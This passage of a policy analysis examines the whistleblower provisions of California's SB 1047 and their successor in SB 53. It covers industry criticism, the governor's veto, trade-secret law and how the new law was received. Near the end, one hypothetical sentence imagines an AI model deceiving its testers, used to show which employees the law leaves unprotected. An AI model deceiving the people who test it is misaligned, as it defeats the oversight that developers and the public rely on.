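Some opponents may not have studied Section 22607 at all. The venture capital association's August 6 letter quotes a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability (NVCA). That wording comes from the "positive safety determination", which the legislature had already removed. Much of the passage closely follows the business coalition's March letter. An organization still arguing against the spring version of the bill may well have missed what the legislature added to the section in July.

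Chamber of Progress, Engine, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Lofgren all opposed the bill but praised CalCompute, its proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Only Lofgren also praised the whistleblower provisions. The others had an obvious opportunity to endorse those provisions but did not, perhaps because they disliked them or because their members cared more about cheap computing power.

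One of the coalition's complaints was indirectly relevant to Section 22607. The coalition said the definition of "critical harm" was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns (California Chamber of Commerce). An employee's right to report a dangerous model depended on the same definition, so if the coalition was correct, the right to report was also very broad. But a phishing campaign would normally have had to cause at least $500 million in damage to count, and the coalition did not apply its complaint to whistleblowers.

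### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. The business coalition had been making the same argument since March. Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

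Although Newsom vetoed the bill, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, which came close to rejecting OpenAI's main point.

Newsom's veto message does not mention whistleblowers. He summarized the bill as a set of safeguards for developers and computing providers plus a new state board, and none of his criticisms was about employees' right to report. His main criticism, that the bill focused only on the largest models, applied less to the whistleblower provisions in Section 22607, which were not limited to reports about those models.

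A California governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but must otherwise sign or veto all of it, so Newsom could not have kept Section 22607 and rejected the rest. He could have invited the legislature to send that section back as a separate bill. In his veto message, he promised to work further with legislators, experts and federal partners on "the appropriate path forward", but did not name any part of SB 1047 that he wanted to see again.

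## Did critics fear the loss of trade secrets, and does the text bear them out?

Anthropic appears to have been the only critic to argue in public that the whistleblower provisions would lead to leaks of companies' intellectual property. The enrolled bill partly supports that argument, because it would have let employees reveal confidential information about conduct that broke no law. But it would have protected only disclosures to two state offices, which would have had to remove confidential material before publishing a complaint.

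### Anthropic's two letters

In a July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. Anthropic accepted the principle of protecting whistleblowers and noted that many laws already do so, but it found the wording of Section 22607 too broad. It warned, without giving an example, of "spurious 'whistleblowing' that leaks IP or disrupts companies" for reasons that had little or nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

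Anthropic wanted the bill's whistleblower section to cover only reports that a company had made false statements about its safety and security protocol or failed to comply with it. It also wanted to delete every whistleblower requirement that mentioned contractors or subcontractors. It wrote that these requirements seemed to cover "anything from data labelers to food vendors" and potentially hundreds of thousands of people.

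The request about false statements and noncompliance followed from the rest of Anthropic's proposal, which let each company decide what went into its SSP. Before any disaster, the state would mostly check that the company published the plan, followed it and told the truth about it, and whistleblowers would help with that. But a company could write a thin plan and follow it faithfully, and an employee who saw a danger that the plan ignored would then have had nothing to report under Section 22607.

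The proposal also had a gap that Anthropic may not have intended. The Attorney General could have sued a company early over "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", but the section would not have protected an employee who revealed such a risk, because it left those risks off the list of things an employee could report.

Anthropic was right that the wording on contractors was broad. The bans on gagging and retaliation applied to a developer's contractors regardless of the work they did, so a caterer could have been covered. But the caterer would only have had to let its staff talk to two state officials without punishment. Only the developer would have had to give notice and run an internal reporting channel.

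Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on August 21, after the legislature had adopted many of the company's suggestions. Anthropic (2024) was not certain, but judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It still complained of "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse". Amodei listed this complaint among miscellaneous issues, next to the short deadline for reporting safety incidents, and thought the state could keep these burdens manageable by using good judgment.

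Anthropic devoted only part of one sentence to leaks of intellectual property in July and did not mention them in its August letter, so they were probably never one of the company's main concerns.

### Other critics

The other published objections do not connect whistleblowers with trade secrets. (A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.) The California Chamber of Commerce did not mention trade secrets in its March letter or its *Floor Alert* (2024), and neither did OpenAI in its August letter.

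Andreessen Horowitz came closest to arguing that the whistleblower provisions would expose trade secrets when it warned Wiener on August 2 that the bill did not protect confidential information in compliance reports. It wrote that competitors or "bad actors" could get this information with a simple request under the California Public Records Act, which gives the public access to government documents. Its objection was to the handling of the required reports, and would have applied equally if the bill had contained no whistleblower section.

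The enrolled bill addresses most of the venture firm's concern about trade secrets. It exempts safety and security protocols and audit reports from the Public Records Act once the Attorney General has them. It has no specific exemption for the annual compliance statement or for reports of safety incidents, so the state would have had to rely on the act's existing exemptions to withhold those.

### The reply, tested against the bill

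Saunders and Kokotajlo gave the only direct defense of the bill on this point. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, dated the day after Amodei's letter, they wrote that SB 1047 protected "legitimate intellectual property interests" by allowing redaction and covering only disclosures to government officials. They also disagreed with some of Anthropic's requests but did not say which. Since most of their letter was about OpenAI, they may not have had Anthropic's warning about leaks in mind.

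They were right about the officials, because the enrolled bill protected only reports to the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner. A trade secret can survive a confidential report to the state because competitors still do not know it. The bill also let the Attorney General request the unredacted safety and security protocol and audit report, so that office would have had access to some of a developer's most sensitive documents even if no employee complained.

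Their point about redaction needs closer examination because the bill had two separate rules. Section 22603 let the developer remove trade secrets from its SSP and audit report before publishing them. Under Section 22607, state officials made the redactions before publishing a complaint, and the company had no right to see the complaint first or to object. An official might not recognize a valuable training method in a page of test results.

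The bill also did not specifically exempt whistleblowers' complaints from public-records requests, though it did exempt safety and security protocols and audit reports. The gap was probably small for complaints to the Attorney General, since the Public Records Act already has an exemption for them. It was less clear whether complaints to the Labor Commissioner would be exempt.

The second ground for a report, an unreasonable risk of critical harm, best supports Anthropic's worry. It required no lawbreaking, and because it covered other companies' models, a report might contain secrets that a business partner had shared in confidence. The section had no exception for trade secrets.

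But the section would not have protected most "spurious" reports, because an employee needed reasonable cause, not just a hunch or a grudge. That cause had to relate to the information she disclosed, which limited what she could hand over. If she had copied the company's entire code base to support a complaint about one test, she could have claimed protection for the test results but probably not for the rest.

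The first ground, noncompliance with Section 22603, was more likely to lead to reports with little connection to catastrophe. A developer could violate that section by skipping an annual review or submitting a form late. Anthropic's version would have had the same problem, because a company can also break its own SSP in trivial ways.

### Trade secrets in existing law

California's general whistleblower law has an exception for trade secrets. Subdivision (g) of Section 1102.5 exempts company policies that protect the confidentiality of trade secrets, and employers' actions against employees who breach that confidentiality. Read literally, this would let a company fire an engineer for giving the Attorney General a trade secret, even as evidence of a crime. A court might read the exception more narrowly, since an employer can call almost any internal document a trade secret.

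SB 1047 preserved the protections that Section 1102.5 gives employees, but it did not copy that section's trade-secret exception. The February version tied its bans to Section 1102.5, so a developer could have argued that the exception applied to them too. The enrolled bill dropped that link, which removed most of the basis for the argument.

Oddly, Anthropic's July letter refers to the Labor Code's whistleblower protections twice but never mentions subdivision (g). A request to copy that exception into Section 22607 would have addressed leaks more directly than a request to narrow the grounds for reporting. But the exception would have defeated the section's purpose, because nearly every unpublished test result at an AI laboratory could count as a trade secret.

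However, a provision of the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. Their only purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

An AI engineer who suspected a crime could therefore already give a trade secret to California's Attorney General without owing her employer damages under trade-secret law. This immunity would also have covered confidential reports that a developer was violating Section 22603. So the reports Anthropic was willing to protect could also have revealed trade secrets, and Congress had already decided that the public interest in those reports came first. SB 1047 would have added protection against dismissal.

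The bill made a bigger change for reports of dangers that broke no law. The federal immunity would not have applied to these reports because they involve no suspected violation, so a company could have tried to sue the employee under federal trade-secret law. She could have replied that the lawsuit was retaliation, which Section 22607 banned. If the report was about a covered model, she might also have argued that the danger pointed to a violation of Section 22603. It is hard to say who would have won, especially since the bill gave way to federal law where they conflicted.

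### Commercial secrets and dangerous details

A leak from an AI company could do two kinds of harm. A rival that learned how a developer trained its model cheaply would gain a commercial advantage, but nobody would be in physical danger. Leaked instructions for making a pathogen could kill people if they worked, even if they had no commercial value. Some leaks could do both kinds of harm. Stolen model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), for example, would help a competitor and might also help a terrorist.

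Anthropic named only intellectual property. Andreessen Horowitz mentioned both competitors and bad actors, but it called the information it wanted to protect "proprietary". No critic argued in 2024 that a whistleblower's evidence could itself be hazardous, or asked whether the Labor Commissioner's office could store it safely.

The risk of exposing dangerous information would have been a better objection than the loss of trade secrets. To show that a model helps people make weapons, an employee may have to hand over what the model wrote. The bill required officials to remove dangerous details from published complaints, but Section 22607 did not say how they should store the originals or which staff could read them.

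### What California enacted in 2025

Wiener later introduced SB 53, whose whistleblower provisions are now in Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. The table compares them with the enrolled SB 1047 and with what Anthropic requested in July 2024.

| | Anthropic's requests | SB 1047 as enrolled | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a report | False statements about the SSP, or noncompliance with it | Noncompliance with Section 22603, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even without lawbreaking | A violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from the developer's activities, resulting from a catastrophic risk |
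| Persons covered | Direct employees of the developer | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Outside and internal recipients | No change requested | Attorney General and Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem |
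| Contractors | Removed from the section | Bound by the bans, and protected if they work on these risks | Not protected |

SB 53 adopted Anthropic's position on contractors, but according to the text published by FindLaw, employees can still report a danger when the company has broken no rule, and the section has no exception for trade secrets. However, the danger must come from the developer's own activities, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

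Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway. In a letter quoted by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September 2025, it praised the bill's "clear whistleblower protections" and noted that they covered "substantial dangers" as well as violations. It did not mention leaks. Anthropic may have been reassured that the bill protected a narrower group of employees, or it may have cared more about the bill's other changes. Either way, it had come to accept a right to report dangers that broke no law, which its 2024 proposal would have removed.

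SB 53 also protects confidential information after a report reaches the state. It exempts reports to the Attorney General from the Public Records Act. When sharing a report with other officials, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. These rules address part of Anthropic's earlier complaint without taking protection away from the person who made the report.

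### How people received the new provisions

The early version of SB 53 contained little more than whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power. Its sponsors argued that AI companies' broad non-disclosure agreements could stop staff from reporting safety concerns to the government. The California Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition when it analyzed the bill for a hearing in April 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* reports that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of the new bill. This response is better evidence of industry opinion than the silence in 2024, because companies that feared whistleblowers now had few other provisions to attack.

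By September the bill also required safety frameworks and incident reports, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups now said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it. They raised trade secrets and whistleblowers as separate complaints. On trade secrets, they feared that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk summaries that companies would send to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

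The groups objected that SB 53's whistleblower provisions rewrote the law "for just one industry". They preferred the existing rules because these depend on whether the reported conduct is illegal, which is a clear standard, whereas researchers may disagree about what counts as a danger. That point is fair, but the groups also claimed that current law already covered AI safety, and their examples were poor. They cited a Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they said protects reports of dangers to public health. The Act actually protects reports of securities fraud and related offenses.

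Other critics thought the final protections were too weak. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), SB 53 covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that this leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees who do other work. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft partly for its broad protections, told a reporter that lawmakers had "winnowed" them down to certain people and certain threats (San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

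These critics have a strong case. An engineer who builds training software may be the first to notice that a model is deceiving its testers, but she may have no official responsibility for safety. If the company has violated SB 53, she can still rely on Section 1102.5, which has an exception for trade secrets. If the company has broken no law, neither SB 53 nor Section 1102.5 protects her report. Limiting SB 53's protection to safety staff may keep some commercial secrets inside the company, since many of the people who know how a model was built do not work on safety. It does much less to contain hazardous information, because the staff it protects are the ones most likely to have it.

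Section 1107.1 was in force by January 1, 2026. The first official figures on its use are due in January 2027, when SB 53 requires the Attorney General to start publishing yearly reports on employees' disclosures. The reports will combine the cases and leave out names. They could show whether employees are using the law, but probably not whether any company has lost a trade secret because of it.
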